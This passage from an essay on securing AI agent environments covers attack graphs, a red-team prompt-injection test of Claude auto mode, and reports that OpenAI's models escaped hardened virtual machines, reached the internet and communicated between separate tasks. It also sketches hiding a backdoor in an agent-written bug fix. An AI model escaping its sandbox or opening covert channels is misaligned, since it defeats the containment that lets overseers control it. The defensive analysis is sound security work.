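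*Securing our frontier model training environment* reports early results in which OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. These results came after the August redesign, so they are stronger evidence for repeated testing than for the design. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the company Cathedral would use its models to challenge its defences. Outside testers may notice assumptions that OpenAI's staff share.

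AISI and Trail of Bits have also used agents to test defences. Their exercises show that agents can find gaps, but not what share they miss. A company could estimate that share by planting harmless gaps and counting how many the agents miss.

An attack may still be possible even if every attempt in a test fails. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode, and Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 200 independent tries would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

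The 720 attempts also came from only 72 scenarios. If all attempts at a scenario would have the same result, the upper limit rises to about 4%. Both figures apply only to attacks like those in the test. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which an outside package's instructions lead the agent to run a second, malicious package. The result is impressive, but it doesn't justify giving the agent credentials it doesn't need.

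### Objections to path-based models

Large attack graphs can contain far more paths than anyone could fix, but one change can block many paths, so teams should count the changes they need to make rather than the paths. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and the attacker can use any of three systems at each stage. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths, and a defender can close all of them by securing the three systems at any one stage. In the Heat-ray study, 78 changes more than halved the number of dangerous starting points.

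Defenders also have to break a traced path quickly. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's advice to have agents create security fixes so that defenders can keep up. Someone still has to check that each fix doesn't break the product or open another path.

Threat models also go out of date, but frequent testing mostly addresses this problem. If gaps open at random times and a company tests once a week, a new gap stays open for three and a half days on average before a test can find it. The intruder in Unit 42's ransomware case needed less than ten hours. Hourly tests would reduce the average to 30 minutes, but only for gaps the tests can find.

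An analyst can partly account for unknown flaws by assuming that one or two components at a time have them and recalculating the graph, as in k-zero-day safety. With 200 components, this takes 200 calculations for single failures and 19,900 for pairs, which a computer can manage. OpenAI's new design likewise assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or computer. But these calculations can't include a component or connection that nobody has recorded.

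The objection that a finished model gives false confidence has no complete answer. Even the small diagram of the support agent's company, which shows an attacker breaking into the build server, leaves out the ordinary release route, in which an engineer approves the agent's code change and the pipeline delivers it to customers. An attacker could still use that route after the company had closed the other two, by hiding a backdoor in a plausible bug fix.

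An invariant might not reveal this route either. "No customer can change the live product without an engineer's approval" would still hold, because the engineer approved the change. The company would have to assess how well engineers review the agent's code, which it cannot learn from a graph.

Other industries deal with false confidence by writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A company can at least record what it tested instead of recording that a system is "secure". For example, it can write that on a particular date it found no path from a customer's ticket to the live product, then list the starting points it tried, its assumptions and the parts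 it could not test.
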